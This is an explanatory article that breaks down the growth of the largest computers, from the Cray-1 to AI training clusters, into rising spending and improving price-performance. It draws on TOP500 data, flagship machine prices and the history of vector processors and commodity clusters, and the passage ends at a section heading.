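# Spending and price-performance in the growth of the largest computers, from the Cray-1 to AI training clusters

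## How spending and price-performance combine in a computer's growth

A supercomputer is one of the fastest computers of its day, used for calculations too large for ordinary machines. From the Cray-1 of 1976 onwards, governments bought most of the largest ones for weapons research, climate models and other science. In the 2020s, companies overtook governments with AI clusters, which are sets of AI chips on one site, connected so that they can train a single large model. Engineers measure the speed of both supercomputers and AI clusters in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is an addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part.

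In June 1993, the fastest computer on the TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, ran at 59.7 gigaflop/s, or 59.7 billion operations per second (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015, *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*). In June 2026, LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, took first place at 2.198 exaflop/s, or 2.198 billion billion operations per second (TOP500, 2026), about 37 million times as fast. Some of the gain came from engineers making each dollar buy more computing, and some came from owners spending more. The proportions matter to anyone extrapolating the trend, because a budget can stop growing for reasons unrelated to chips.

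### Growth factors and logarithmic shares

The accounting rests on an identity:

speed = dollars spent × speed per dollar

A computer's price-performance is its speed per inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware, so its speed equals inflation-adjusted hardware spending times price-performance. This is true by definition, and it is useful mainly for comparing two machines from different years, because the growth factors multiply. If spending triples and price-performance doubles, speed rises sixfold.

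Suppose a laboratory buys a computer for $100 million and replaces it six years later with one for $400 million. Both prices are in the same year's dollars.

| | First machine | Six years later | Growth factor | Doublings | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $100 million | $400 million | 4 | 2 | 1.26x |
| Speed per million dollars | 1 petaflop/s | 16 petaflop/s | 16 | 4 | 1.59x |
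| Speed | 100 petaflop/s | 6,400 petaflop/s | 64 | 6 | 2.00x |

(A petaflop is a million billion operations.) Percentages are no help in dividing up the credit. Spending rose by 300 percent and price-performance by 1,500 percent, and those do not add up to the 6,300 percent by which speed rose. Doublings do add up: two plus four is six. A count of doublings is a logarithm to base 2, and a logarithm to any other base gives the same proportions. So spending's share of the growth is

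log(spending growth factor) ÷ log(speed growth factor)

which comes to two sixths, or a third. Growth is spending-led when this share exceeds one half, so the laboratory's was not. With a flat budget its new machine would have been 16 times as fast as the old one, a growth rate of 1.59x a year where it actually had 2x.

The same arithmetic works for any set of factors whose product is speed. TOP500 systems grew 1.91x a year until 2008. Strohmaier and colleagues expected 1.59x a year from better chips and attributed the remaining factor of 1.20x to machines with more processors. Spending can grow at a different rate from the number of processors because chip prices change. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6x a year in the leading AI clusters of 2019 to 2025, while hardware cost grew 1.9x a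 year. The cost of each chip, including its portion of the servers and cables, therefore grew about 1.2x a year, and an analyst who counted only chips would underestimate spending's share of the growth.

The calculated share of growth assigned to spending or price-performance also doesn't prove what caused the growth. Large orders get discounts (Pilz and colleagues cite an analysts' figure that implies 33 percent for Microsoft), so a bigger budget can itself raise the speed a dollar buys.

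### From a cluster's speed to a training run

Training compute is the total number of operations that go into one AI model. It has two more factors:

training compute = cluster speed × running time × fraction of peak speed achieved

The last factor is necessary because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Pilz and colleagues assume that this factor averages 40 percent. A cluster with a peak of 10²⁰ FLOP/s that trains a model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The formula should include only the speed of the chips used in the run. In the same data, the largest company clusters were about ten times as fast as the largest known training runs required.

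Longer training runs account for a little under a quarter of the growth in training compute, measured in logarithms. The speed of the largest company clusters rose 3.0x a year and the length of the largest training runs rose 1.4x a year. The product is 4.2x, the same as the estimate Pilz and colleagues cite for the yearly growth of training compute between 2018 and 2024. The data are less exact than this match suggests. When Pilz and colleagues calculated the speed each run needed, it grew 3.4x a year, although the difference from 3.0x is not statistically significant.

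Neither of the added factors can grow for long. Developers who start at 40 percent of peak performance can gain at most a factor of 2.5 in total. If training runs start at 100 days and lengthen 1.4x a year, after five years they would last almost a year and a half, and better chips would go on sale before they finished.

### Moore's law and the price of a computation

Most of the long rise in price-performance comes from shrinking transistors, the switches that make up a chip's circuits. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of transistors per square inch of chip had doubled every year since the invention of the integrated circuit, and he expected this to continue. The version now in common use is a doubling every 18 months, or 1.59x a year. Transistor counts on actual processors grew a little more slowly. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*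 gives 2,300 transistors for the first logic chip, in 1971, and 42 million for the Pentium 4 of November 2000. That is growth of 1.40x a year, or a doubling roughly every two years.

How much higher transistor density lowers the price of computing depends on the cost of processing silicon and on how designers use the transistors. A chip factory's costs depend largely on the area of silicon it processes. If a square inch costs about the same to process but holds twice as many transistors, each transistor costs about half as much. If the cost per square inch rises, the saving is smaller. Designers then have to use the cheaper transistors to do more arithmetic. For decades they did this partly by making each processor core faster. When that stalled, they put more cores on each chip, which Strohmaier and colleagues found was enough to keep the speed of whole processors rising.

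*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) measures the cost of computation rather than counting transistors. The economist Nordhaus collected prices and speeds for 253 computing devices, from nineteenth-century calculating machines to the personal computers of 2006, and set the speed of a person with pencil and paper at one. (Someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds works at about that speed.) No single test suits both an adding machine and a PC, so he linked several: addition times for the oldest devices, formulas that combine speed with memory for early computers, and suites of real programs for recent ones. Errors can build up across such links, so a colleague checked the result by having a Dell PC do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The PC was 470 billion times as fast as manual calculation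 in this test, close to the 410 billion in the linked index.

After inflation, the price of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Nordhaus gives two trillion in his conclusions, but over a century and a half the difference barely changes the yearly rate. Nearly all of the fall came after 1945. He puts the decline at 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64 percent a year after that. These are logarithmic rates, in which a doubling counts as 69 percent, so price-performance grew by factors of 1.45x and 1.90x a year.

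The pace of price-performance growth varied much more than the averages suggest. In Nordhaus's regression, price-performance grew only 1.24x a year in the decade after 1975, which began just as the Cray-1 arrived, and 2.10x a year in the decade after 1985. A constant budget would have bought about 9 times the performance by the end of the earlier decade and about 1,700 times by the end of the later one. A budget that grew 1.2x a year would therefore have accounted for 46 percent of a computer's growth in the decade after 1975 and 20 percent in the decade after 1985.

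Nordhaus's series consists mostly of ordinary computers, so it is a better guide to the trend in supercomputer prices than to their level. IBM's Blue Horizon had a list price of $50 million in 2002 for 1,700 gigaflop/s, or about $30,000 per gigaflop/s. He estimated that this was 34 times the price per gigaflop/s of a Dell PC in 2004. At the rate prices fell in his series, the two-year gap accounts for a factor of about 3.4, which leaves the supercomputer roughly ten times as expensive.

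### How the TOP500 measures speed

Hans Meuer and Erich Strohmaier started the TOP500 in 1993, when every manufacturer could find some measure by which its machine was the fastest. Strohmaier and colleagues recall performance "estimates" for computers that did not reliably work or did not exist. The founders therefore required a measured result from one benchmark. They chose LINPACK because far more machines had results for it than for any other benchmark. With the best alternative, they could have ranked at most 40 percent of the systems. The list has appeared twice a year since. In November, TOP500 (2026) reported only 27 new systems and no change in the top ten.

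LINPACK measures how long a computer takes to solve a dense system of linear equations, in which practically every unknown appears in every equation. The operators choose the number of equations, *n*, and usually make it as large as the memory allows. The prescribed method takes about ⅔*n*³ operations, and the speed is this number divided by the time taken. With ten million equations the formula gives 6.7 × 10²⁰ operations, so a machine that finishes in 667 seconds has run at one exaflop/s. Because the operations are calculated from the formula and not counted during the run, the rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* forbid Strassen's method, a shortcut for multiplying matrices that needs fewer operations and would make the calculated speed too high.

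The best result is the measured speed, which the list labels Rmax. Beside it stands the peak speed, Rpeak, which is a calculation on paper. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* offers the example of an Itanium 2 processor that completes four operations per clock cycle at 1.5 billion cycles a second, for a peak of 6 gigaflop/s. Add up the processors and the result is a speed that no program can exceed. LineShine reaches 80 percent of its peak on LINPACK and Aurora, an American machine, 51 percent. The choice can even decide who comes first. El Capitan, the American computer that LineShine displaced, has the higher peak of the two, 2.82 exaflop/s against 2.74. (Many scientific programs run far below either figure, since LINPACK makes light demands on memory.)

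Most large AI clusters are missing from the list because entry is voluntary and companies have little reason to interrupt paying work to run a benchmark. Researchers estimate their speed by multiplying the number of chips by the manufacturer's advertised maximum speed per chip. So figures for AI clusters are generally peak speeds, while the familiar figures for government machines are measured speeds.

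### Precision

A larger distortion comes from precision, the number of bits used for each number. LINPACK requires 64 bits, or about 16 decimal digits, as does most scientific computing. AI training works with much less precise numbers. Developers moved from 32 bits to 16 in the late 2010s and have since begun to use 8. Shorter numbers take up less memory and need less circuitry to multiply, so the same chip can process many more of them per second. *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List* (Strohmaier, 2018) gave two peak speeds for Summit, then the new number one: 200 petaflops for simulation and 3.3 exaops for AI. The AI figure is more than 16 times higher, for the same hardware at the same price.

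Comparing computers at different numerical precisions can be badly misleading. Colossus, the cluster of the AI company xAI, had a 16-bit peak of 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in March 2025, about 70 times El Capitan's 64-bit peak. With both machines at 16 bits, Colossus's lead falls to about 4.5 times, since Pilz and colleagues put El Capitan at 22 percent of Colossus. A single trend line from 64-bit supercomputers to 16-bit clusters therefore shows a jump in price-performance that comes mostly from the change in precision. Some of the gain is real, because developers got more training out of each dollar by giving up bits they did not need. But this gain is limited to one or a few steps, since few bits are left to remove after going from 32 to 8.

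### Which dollars to count

Dollar figures need as much care as speeds because of inflation. At 3 percent a year, prices rise 4.4-fold in fifty years, so a $10 million machine at the start and a $44 million machine at the end represent the same real spending. Using nominal dollars overstates the growth of spending and understates that of price-performance by the same factor. These errors are easy to miss because they cancel in the total. The correction has to use a broad price index. A computer price index falls as computers improve, so adjusting with it would count technical progress as growth in spending.

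Nordhaus estimated the cost of using a computer, which includes operating costs as well as interest and depreciation on the purchase price, spread over 2,000 hours a year. Pilz and colleagues count only the purchase of hardware. Where an owner has not published a price, they multiply the number of chips by the price per chip, add allowances for servers and networking, and subtract a 15 percent discount, which brings the total to about 1.7 times the price of the bare chips. They expect the true cost to be within a factor of three of the estimate 90 percent of the time. On this basis, the hardware for Colossus cost $7 billion. At the $11.7 million per megawatt that they quote for data centres, the building and power supply for a 300-megawatt site would add about $3.5 billion, not including electricity.

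Published prices for government machines, by contrast, may include too much. Some contracts cover several years of operation, and some programmes also pay for the design of a new processor. LineShine, for example, runs on a custom chip. Counting the whole programme as the price of one machine makes its price-performance look poor, while leaving out the development money makes it look better than any other buyer could have obtained. Discounts also make prices harder to compare. According to trade-press reports that Pilz and colleagues cite, Oak Ridge National Laboratory got close to 50 percent off the accelerators in Summit, and companies have historically paid 1.5 to 2 times as much for their chips as the national laboratories did.

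## What flagship supercomputers cost, from the Cray-1 to El Capitan

Prices for flagship supercomputers have to come from contracts, audits and the trade press, because governments rarely publish them in one place. According to GAO's audit for Congress, *Department of Energy Does Not Effectively Manage Its Supercomputers* (1998), the US Energy Department owned about 17 percent of the world's supercomputing capacity in 1997, but nobody there knew at any given time how many supercomputers it had or what they cost.

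*Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant*, an article in the trade publication The Next Platform, collects many of the prices. In 2023 dollars, it lists a 1977 Cray-1A at $36.8 million, a 1986 Cray X-MP/48 at $46 million and the 1997 ASCI Red at $72 million. It lists two 2008 machines, Roadrunner and Jaguar, at $140 million and $215 million. The article contains errors, such as pricing one machine at $188 billion instead of $188 million, so its figures need checking.

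### Checking the prices

The National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado was the first buyer to put a Cray-1A into production. It paid $8.86 million, including nearly $1 million for disks, according to NCAR's *CRI Cray-1A S/N 3*. US consumer prices rose 4.1-fold between 1977 and 2018 and 5.0-fold between 1977 and 2023, so the machine cost $36.7 million in 2018 dollars and $44.5 million in 2023 dollars. The published figure of $36.8 million is therefore almost certainly in 2018 dollars. An earlier article, The Next Platform's *HPC Provides Big Bang, But Needs Big Bucks, Too* (2018), supports this. It says a $500 million computer costs 13.6 times as much as a Cray-1A, which also implies a price of $36.8 million for the Cray. Converting the older prices to 2023 dollars raises them by 21 percent.

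The X-MP/48 passes the same test. NCAR's *CRI Cray X-MP* lists $14.6 million for the computer, $3.5 million for a solid-state disk and $2 million for ordinary disks, a total of $20.1 million, or $46 million in 2018 dollars. The computer's peak speed was 941 megaflop/s (million operations per second). Some sources give lower speeds, partly because some X-MP/48s had a slower clock. The one at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, for example, had a peak of 840 megaflop/s (SDSC 1985).

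The sources disagree more about ASCI Red, the first big machine of the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), the Energy Department's programme for simulating nuclear weapons. The Next Platform's $72 million is equivalent to about $46 million in 1997 dollars, but GAO put the cost at about $55 million. The table uses GAO's figure.

| Machine | Year | Peak speed | Price at the time | Price in 2023 dollars | 2023 dollars per gigaflop/s |
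|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1A | 1977 | 160 megaflop/s | $8.86 million | $45 million | $278 million |
| Cray X-MP/48 | 1986 | 941 megaflop/s | $20.1 million | $56 million | $59 million |
| ASCI Red | 1997 | 1.8 teraflop/s | $55 million | $104 million | $58,000 |
| Earth Simulator | 2002 | 41 teraflop/s | $350 million | $590 million | $14,500 |
| Roadrunner | 2008 | 1.38 petaflop/s | about $120 million | $170 million | $120 |
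| Jaguar | 2008 | 1.38 petaflop/s | about $185 million | $260 million | $190 |
| K computer | 2011 | 11.3 petaflop/s | ¥79.3 billion ($880 million) | $1,190 million | $105 |
| Summit | 2018 | 200 petaflop/s | about $200 million | $240 million | $1.20 |
| Fugaku | 2020 | 537 petaflop/s | at least ¥57.7 billion ($520 million) | at least $620 million | at least $1.15 |
| Frontier | 2022 | 1.69 exaflop/s | about $600 million | $625 million | $0.37 |
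| Aurora | 2023 | 1.98 exaflop/s | $500 million before a write-off | $500 million | $0.25 |
| El Capitan | 2024 | 2.82 exaflop/s | $600 million | $580 million | $0.21 |

Amounts are adjusted to 2023 dollars using US consumer prices, and yen are converted at the average exchange rate for each year of spending. The prices of Roadrunner, Jaguar, Summit, Frontier and Aurora come only from The Next Platform. The Energy Department bought Summit together with a sister machine, Sierra, and The Next Platform divided the contract between them itself, at around $1,000 per teraflop/s. The Earth Simulator's $350 million price also comes from The Next Platform, and its speed comes from IPSJ Computer Museum's *Earth Simulator*. Fugaku's speed comes from HPCwire Japan. Kankeiren's *京速コンピュータ「京」* gives the K computer's measured speed as 10.51 petaflop/s, 93 percent of its peak.

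### From the Cray-1A to El Capitan

El Capitan cost about 13 times as much as the Cray-1A after inflation and has a peak speed 17.6 billion times as high. The price doubled 3.7 times and the speed 34 times, so spending accounts for 11 percent of the growth, measured in doublings. With the uncorrected price of $36.8 million for the Cray, the increase in price is 16-fold and the share is 12 percent, so The Next Platform's mistake about the year of its dollars has little effect on the result.

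Over the 47 years, the price grew an average of 1.06x a year, price-performance 1.56x and speed 1.65x. At El Capitan's price per gigaflop/s, the Cray-1A's $45 million would have bought about 215 petaflop/s, slightly more than Summit had in 2018. By this measure, rising budgets put the largest machine about six years ahead of where a flat budget would have put it.

The Next Platform draws a different conclusion from similar numbers, arguing that the cost per teraflop/s has not fallen quite as fast as the price of the top machines has risen. This cannot be right as stated, because its own figures show the cost per teraflop/s falling by a factor of about a billion while the price rose 16-fold. The Next Platform's *Show Me The Money*, from 2015, makes the point more carefully. Between the Cray-1A and the machines then due by 2018, speed was expected to rise more than a billionfold but speed per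 dollar only 225 million-fold, because the price would rise fivefold. That increase is a real problem for buyers, but it accounts for 2.3 of the 30 doublings in speed.

No plausible error in the prices could make spending account for most of the growth over the whole period. Spending's share would be 14 percent if El Capitan cost twice the table's price, and 8 percent if it cost half the table's price. The share would reach one half only if El Capitan had cost $5.9 trillion.

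Adjusting for inflation matters more over shorter periods. NCAR compared its X-MP with its first computer, a CDC 3600 of 1963, and found that performance had improved about 430-fold while the cost of a new supercomputer had risen about sixfold. By those figures, higher spending would account for 30 percent of the growth. But consumer prices rose 3.6-fold in those years. If NCAR didn't adjust its costs for inflation, the real increase in cost was about 1.7-fold, and spending's share drops to 9 percent.

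### When budgets rose fastest

The long average conceals a late change. The next table splits the 47 years at four American machines.

| Step | Price rose by a factor of | Speed rose by a factor of | Price, per year | Price-performance, per year | Spending's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1A to X-MP/48, 1977–1986 | 1.25 | 5.9 | 1.03x | 1.19x | 13% |
| X-MP/48 to ASCI Red, 1986–1997 | 1.87 | 1,900 | 1.06x | 1.88x | 8% |
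| ASCI Red to Roadrunner, 1997–2008 | 1.63 | 760 | 1.05x | 1.75x | 7% |
| Roadrunner to Summit, 2008–2018 | 1.43 | 145 | 1.04x | 1.59x | 7% |
| Summit to El Capitan, 2018–2024 | 2.40 | 14 | 1.16x | 1.34x | 33% |

The slow start and later acceleration of price-performance match what Nordhaus found for ordinary computers. ASCI Red also gained from using mass-produced PC processors.

American prices jumped just after ASCI Red, so they climbed less steadily than the table suggests. GAO reported a price of about $135 million for ASCI Red's successor at Los Alamos, ASCI Blue Mountain. That is roughly $250 million in 2023 dollars, slightly more than Summit cost twenty years later. The programme's total estimated budget for fiscal years 1996 to 2001 also rose, from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion, according to GAO's *DOE Needs to Improve Oversight of the $5 Billion Strategic Computing Initiative* (1999).

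Peak speed rose from 3.1 teraflop/s on Blue Mountain in 1998 to 200 petaflop/s on Summit in 2018, or 1.74x a year, with no increase in the real price. Chips improved quickly for much of that time, so the rate is not a forecast of later growth. Between Summit and El Capitan, price-performance grew only 1.34x a year.

Budgets rose fastest in that last step, and nearly all at once. In 2018 the Energy Department invited bids for machines at $400 million to $600 million each, and Frontier's price was at the top of that range. El Capitan, two years later, cost slightly less after inflation. Slower growth in price-performance explains a smaller part of the rise in spending's share. If price-performance had kept growing 1.59x a year, spending's share would still have been 24 percent with the same budgets.

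The 33 percent figure is much less certain than the 11 percent for the whole period, because it depends on fewer than four doublings of speed and on an estimated price for Summit. If Summit cost $300 million, the share falls to 18 percent. Summit may also have been unusually cheap. Its budget was fixed four years before delivery, and The Next Platform noted that memory, flash and GPU prices had all risen in that time, with the manufacturers absorbing the increases.

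Prices for the next generation are still guesses. The Next Platform estimates $4 billion for Discovery, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects in 2028, but also mentions a reported figure of $500 million. If Discovery reaches the 6.8 exaflop/s that the publication estimates, it would cost 59 cents per gigaflop/s at the higher price, nearly three times as much as El Capitan, and 7 cents at the lower price.

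### Blue Waters and Aurora

The University of Illinois ordered its Blue Waters supercomputer from IBM, which planned to build it from liquid-cooled Power 775 machines with unusually fast internal connections. IBM withdrew in 2011, and the university's supercomputing centre bought a Cray machine for $188 million and gave it the same name. According to The Next Platform, IBM's version would have cost $1.5 billion, eight times as much.

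The $1.5 billion figure is probably not a price IBM ever quoted to the university. In its 2015 article, The Next Platform included a fully loaded Power 775 cluster at list price and added that, to its knowledge, nobody had bought one. Its 2018 article identified this cluster with the original Blue Waters. National laboratories can pay far less than list price, but even at half price IBM's machine would have cost four times as much as Cray's. The university ended up with a cheaper design rather than a larger budget, so a price series that included the $1.5 billion would show a surge in spending that never happened.

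Aurora distorts the series in the other direction. Argonne National Laboratory was to receive a 180-petaflop/s machine in 2018. The plan changed to a one-exaflop/s machine in 2021, and the lab got one of nearly two exaflop/s in 2023. Intel wrote off $300 million of the $500 million deal because of the delays. The Next Platform subtracts the write-off to get a price of $200 million, or 10 cents per gigaflop/s, half what El Capitan cost per gigaflop/s.

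But a write-off is a loss in the seller's accounts and does not by itself show that the buyer paid less. Intel could have made the same loss by overrunning its costs on a fixed-price contract. Either way, Intel bore part of the machine's cost, so no one else could have bought one at the 10-cent price.

### Japanese prices and the cost of a new processor

Japan's government paid to develop the K computer's processor as well as to build the machine. The official evaluation, the Cabinet Office's *スーパーコンピュータ「京」の開発・整備 事後評価結果* (2013), covers a project that cost ¥111.1 billion in all. About ¥79.3 billion went on the computer, ¥19.3 billion on buildings and ¥12.6 billion on application software. The ¥79.3 billion includes several years of design, prototypes and tuning, and the Cabinet Office attributes ¥49.0 billion of it to manufacturing.

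The design also changed during the project. The first plan combined a 10-petaflop/s section of conventional processors with a 3-petaflop/s section of vector processors, which apply one instruction to a list of numbers. According to the Cabinet Office, dropping the vector section saved ¥12.4 billion over two years, and the revised plan allocated ¥9.0 billion to improvements such as doubling the internal network's performance.

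Development costs explain only part of the K computer's high price. The full ¥79.3 billion comes to $78 per gigaflop/s in the dollars of the time, and manufacturing alone comes to about $51. The Next Platform listed China's Tianhe-1A, a 2010 machine with Intel and Nvidia processors, at $95 million for 4.7 petaflop/s, or $20 per gigaflop/s. Development accounts for a little under half of the difference between the two machines. The rest comes from the K computer's use of a processor made in small numbers and from other differences in design.

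Fugaku's budget also combines development and manufacture. Japan's science ministry (MEXT 2022) lists ¥12.3 billion for development in fiscal years 2014 to 2017 and ¥45.4 billion for "development and manufacture" in the next two years. The published budget lines don't show how the second amount was split. The total of ¥57.7 billion is a minimum, because Fugaku did not enter full service until 2021, after the years these figures cover. The whole Earth Simulator project cost ¥60 billion, or about $480 million at the 2002 exchange rate, which is over a third more than the price in the table.

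Higher spending accounts for more than half of the growth in speed at each step up to a Japanese machine in the table. From ASCI Red to the Earth Simulator, the price rose 5.7-fold and speed 23-fold, so spending accounts for 56 percent of the growth. From Jaguar to the K computer, its share is 72 percent, or 52 percent if only K's manufacturing cost counts. From Summit to Fugaku, it is about 95 percent, because price and speed both rose roughly 2.6-fold, although Fugaku's price includes development and Summit's is an estimate. The high prices of the Earth Simulator and the K computer did not last. Roadrunner cost less than a third as much as the Earth Simulator, and Summit cost about a fifth as much as K. Frontier cost about as much as the minimum for Fugaku but was three times as fast.

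### What a contract price includes

American prices also cover different things. GAO warned that some contracts included maintenance, software or help with developing the computer. The effect can be large. Blue Pacific and Blue Mountain, two contemporary machines in its report, had almost the same planned peak speed, 3.2 and 3.1 teraflop/s, but cost about $95 million and $135 million. That 40 percent difference is as large as the real price increase between Roadrunner and Summit.

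El Capitan's price is better documented than most, but still uncertain. The Department of Energy's *DOE's NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer* (2019) gave the price as $600 million. A stock-market filing by Cray, reproduced in GeekWire's *Cray to develop insanely fast $600M El Capitan supercomputer*, put the contract at about $523 million, which covered the final machine, several smaller systems and services. The parties also agreed to adjust the machine's price or size if memory and storage prices changed, and these adjustments could total more than $100 million.

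The planned speed changed even more than the price might have. Cray announced 1.5 exaflop/s in 2019, and HPE (2020), which had bought Cray, raised this to 2 exaflop/s the next year. The finished machine reaches 2.82 exaflop/s. If the price stayed at $600 million, the cost per gigaflop/s fell from 40 cents at the announcement to 21 cents for the finished machine. An analyst who uses the announced price and speed can therefore be wrong by nearly a factor of two.

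Purchase prices also exclude operating costs. The seven laboratories in the GAO audit spent about $300 million on supercomputers in fiscal years 1994 to 1997 and another $526 million operating them. The table therefore covers the price of the largest machines, not all government spending on supercomputing.

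## How clusters of mass-market processors replaced vector supercomputers

Price-performance grew 1.88x a year from the X-MP/48 to ASCI Red, much faster than before, partly because the type of processor changed. The Cray machines used vector processors designed for scientific work and sold in small numbers, while ASCI Red used PC processors.

### What a vector processor did

Because a vector processor applies one instruction to a whole list, it can overlap the work on successive numbers. Suppose a program adds two lists of 64 numbers, and each addition takes six steps of one clock cycle. A simple scalar processor finishes each addition before it starts the next, so it needs 384 cycles. A vector processor's adder takes in a new pair every cycle, like an assembly line, so the last result comes out after 69 cycles.

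A vector supercomputer's memory had to keep up with its arithmetic units. Each addition reads two eight-byte numbers and writes one, so McCalpin (1989) calculated in *ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS*, an online discussion among computer designers and users, that a single pipeline doing one addition per cycle needs 24 bytes of memory traffic per cycle. Ordinary memory chips were too slow for this, so designers had to divide the memory into many banks and read from them in turn. Robert Colwell, of the small supercomputer maker Multiflow, wrote in the same discussion that supercomputers were expensive because they had to run all their arithmetic units at full speed and use all their memory bandwidth.

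Vector supercomputers were not always expensive for what they did. *Getting Up to Speed* (2005), the National Research Council's study of American supercomputing, charts computing costs since the 1940s. On that chart, a unit of sustained computing cost roughly the same on the Cray-1 as on the Apple II, which was the best value of its day.

Makers typically sold fewer than 100 of each vector model, so each customer paid a large part of the design cost. *Evans and Sutherland quits the superbusiness* (Stein and Brooks, 1989) discussed a company that had just abandoned its supercomputer. In it, Brooks pointed to the Cray-3, which cost more than $100 million to develop and might sell a few tens of machines. Split among 30 buyers, that is at least $3.3 million each, excluding hardware. Spread over a million chips, the same $100 million adds $100 to the price of each.

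### Brooks's prediction

Eugene Brooks worked at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the largest buyers of supercomputers. In October 1989 he wrote that the best microprocessors (complete processors on one chip) already beat supercomputers on scalar programs and would overtake them on vector programs within a few years. He expected future supercomputers to contain hundreds or thousands of these "killer micros", leaving makers little to design except the network that connected them.

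High sales also paid for better engineering. Makers of mass-market chips could afford to tune circuits by hand, while designers of custom processors used simpler methods. By 2004, according to the National Research Council, custom processors reached only a quarter of the clock rate and scalar speed of mass-market ones made with comparable technology.

Some of McCalpin's programs ran more than 100 times as fast on a vector supercomputer as on a microprocessor workstation. He doubted that chip makers would ever pay for the memory bandwidth to close the gap, because their other customers had no use for it. He also doubted that thousands of general-purpose chips would work well together.

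The second doubt was based on Amdahl's law. If 1 percent of a program's running time consists of steps that must happen in sequence, adding processors can't make the program more than 100 times as fast. But larger machines can be used for larger problems, in which the sequential steps are often a smaller part of the work. In 1987 a team at Sandia National Laboratories used about a thousand processors to make programs run 400 to 600 times as fast (Bell 2015, *Supercomputers The Amazing Race*).

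Public money also helped. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent over $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, some of it on parallel computers. Most of the start-ups it supported went bankrupt or were sold, and larger companies hired their engineers. The prices of later machines leave out most of this spending, so they understate the cost of the move to microprocessors.

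### Beowulf clusters

Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker took Brooks's idea further in 1994 by using a mass-market network too. They worked at a research centre attached to NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, which wanted a gigaflop/s machine for $50,000. Their first machine, Beowulf, had 16 Intel DX4 processors joined by ordinary Ethernet, according to Merkey's *Beowulf History*. The name came to cover any cluster of PCs with an off-the-shelf network and free software, usually Linux.

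The first Beowulf clusters were slow. Sterling and Savarese (1999), in *A Coming of Age for Beowulf-Class Computing*, put their peak speed at about 320 megaflop/s and their speed on demanding programs at about 70 megaflop/s. By the third generation, the peak was 3.2 gigaflop/s and real programs sustained 1.2 gigaflop/s. Loki, a third-generation machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had 16 Pentium Pro processors and cost about $50,000. Avalon, which followed there in 1998, had 70 Alpha workstation processors and cost $152,000. Their builders entered both machines for the Gordon Bell Prize for price-performance, which Beowulf clusters won two years running.

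| Machine | Year | Type of processor | Price at the time | Peak speed | Price per gigaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loki | 1996 | PC | about $50,000 | 3.2 gigaflop/s | $16,000 |
| ASCI Red | 1997 | PC | $55 million | 1.8 teraflop/s | $31,000 |
| Avalon | 1998 | Workstation | $152,000 | 75 gigaflop/s | $2,000 |
| Earth Simulator | 2002 | Vector | $350 million | 41 teraflop/s | $8,500 |

The Earth Simulator cost four times as much per gigaflop/s as a cluster four years older. Interpolating between ASCI Red and Jaguar, which also used mass-market processors, gives a 2002 cost of about $4,300 per gigaflop/s in 2023 dollars. The Earth Simulator cost $14,500 per gigaflop/s, or about $20,600 at the $500 million price given in *Getting Up to Speed*. The vector machine was therefore three to five times as expensive per gigaflop/s as large microprocessor machines of its time.

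PC clusters were cheaper still. Sterling and Savarese compared them with tightly connected commercial parallel computers of the same generation, with the same number of processors and the same amount of memory. The commercial machines cost 8 to 12 times as much relative to the peak speed of each node (one of the separate computers in a cluster). PC clusters had only about a fourfold advantage over commercial clusters of workstations. The comparison leaves out costs, such as support, that commercial prices include, and commercial buyers often paid well below list price. A university that already had Linux administrators could run a Beowulf cluster for little extra money, but one without them had to hire staff.

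Few buyers took the saving in cash. Sterling and Savarese observed that they usually spent the same budget and got a faster computer.

### ASCI Red and the weapons laboratories

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and its laboratories then needed simulations to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. The ASCI programme paid for the computers, including ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia using the same kind of processor as Loki. ASCI Red's peak of 1.8 teraflop/s would need about 9,000 processors at Loki's 200 megaflop/s each.

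In 1997, ASCI Red became the first machine on the TOP500 to exceed one teraflop/s, and it held first place for seven lists in a row, according to *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers* (Khan, Sim and colleagues, 2021). In *Ultracomputers* (1992), the computer designer Gordon Bell recalled that he had expected traditional vector machines to take until 2000 to reach that speed.

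ASCI Red cost about twice as much per gigaflop/s as Loki, which used the same class of chip. Much of the extra money presumably went on the fast custom network and the engineering needed to make thousands of processors work as one computer. In 1997 those processors together ran a gravitational simulation of 322 million particles at 430 gigaflop/s, about a third of the machine's LINPACK speed.

The programme's next machines, Blue Pacific, Blue Mountain and White, also used microprocessors. These repeated choices by an agency with large budgets and demanding programs are better evidence for Brooks's claim than the small clusters are, since a buyer with $50,000 could not have bought a vector supercomputer anyway.

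### Vector machines and clusters on the TOP500

In 1993 Cray accounted for about a third of the total LINPACK speed on the TOP500, and the three Japanese makers of vector machines for another 22 percent. A decade later IBM, which had not been on the list in 1993, accounted for more than half with machines based on microprocessors.

The National Research Council classified every system on the lists from June 1993 to June 2004 as "custom" if both its processors and network were specially made, "commodity" if both came off the shelf, and "hybrid" if it combined the two. Hybrids such as ASCI Red displaced many custom machines during the 1990s. The first commodity system, an experiment at Berkeley, appeared in 1997, but large numbers followed only in 2001 and 2002. No commodity system reached the top 20 before mid-2001. By June 2004, they held 12 of those places and made up over 60 percent of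 the whole list.

These shares overstate the shift in spending. Custom machines cost more for the same LINPACK speed, so they made up a larger share of spending than of the ranking. The ranking also omitted many classified machines, which were more often custom, and many company clusters.

### Why the gain could happen only once

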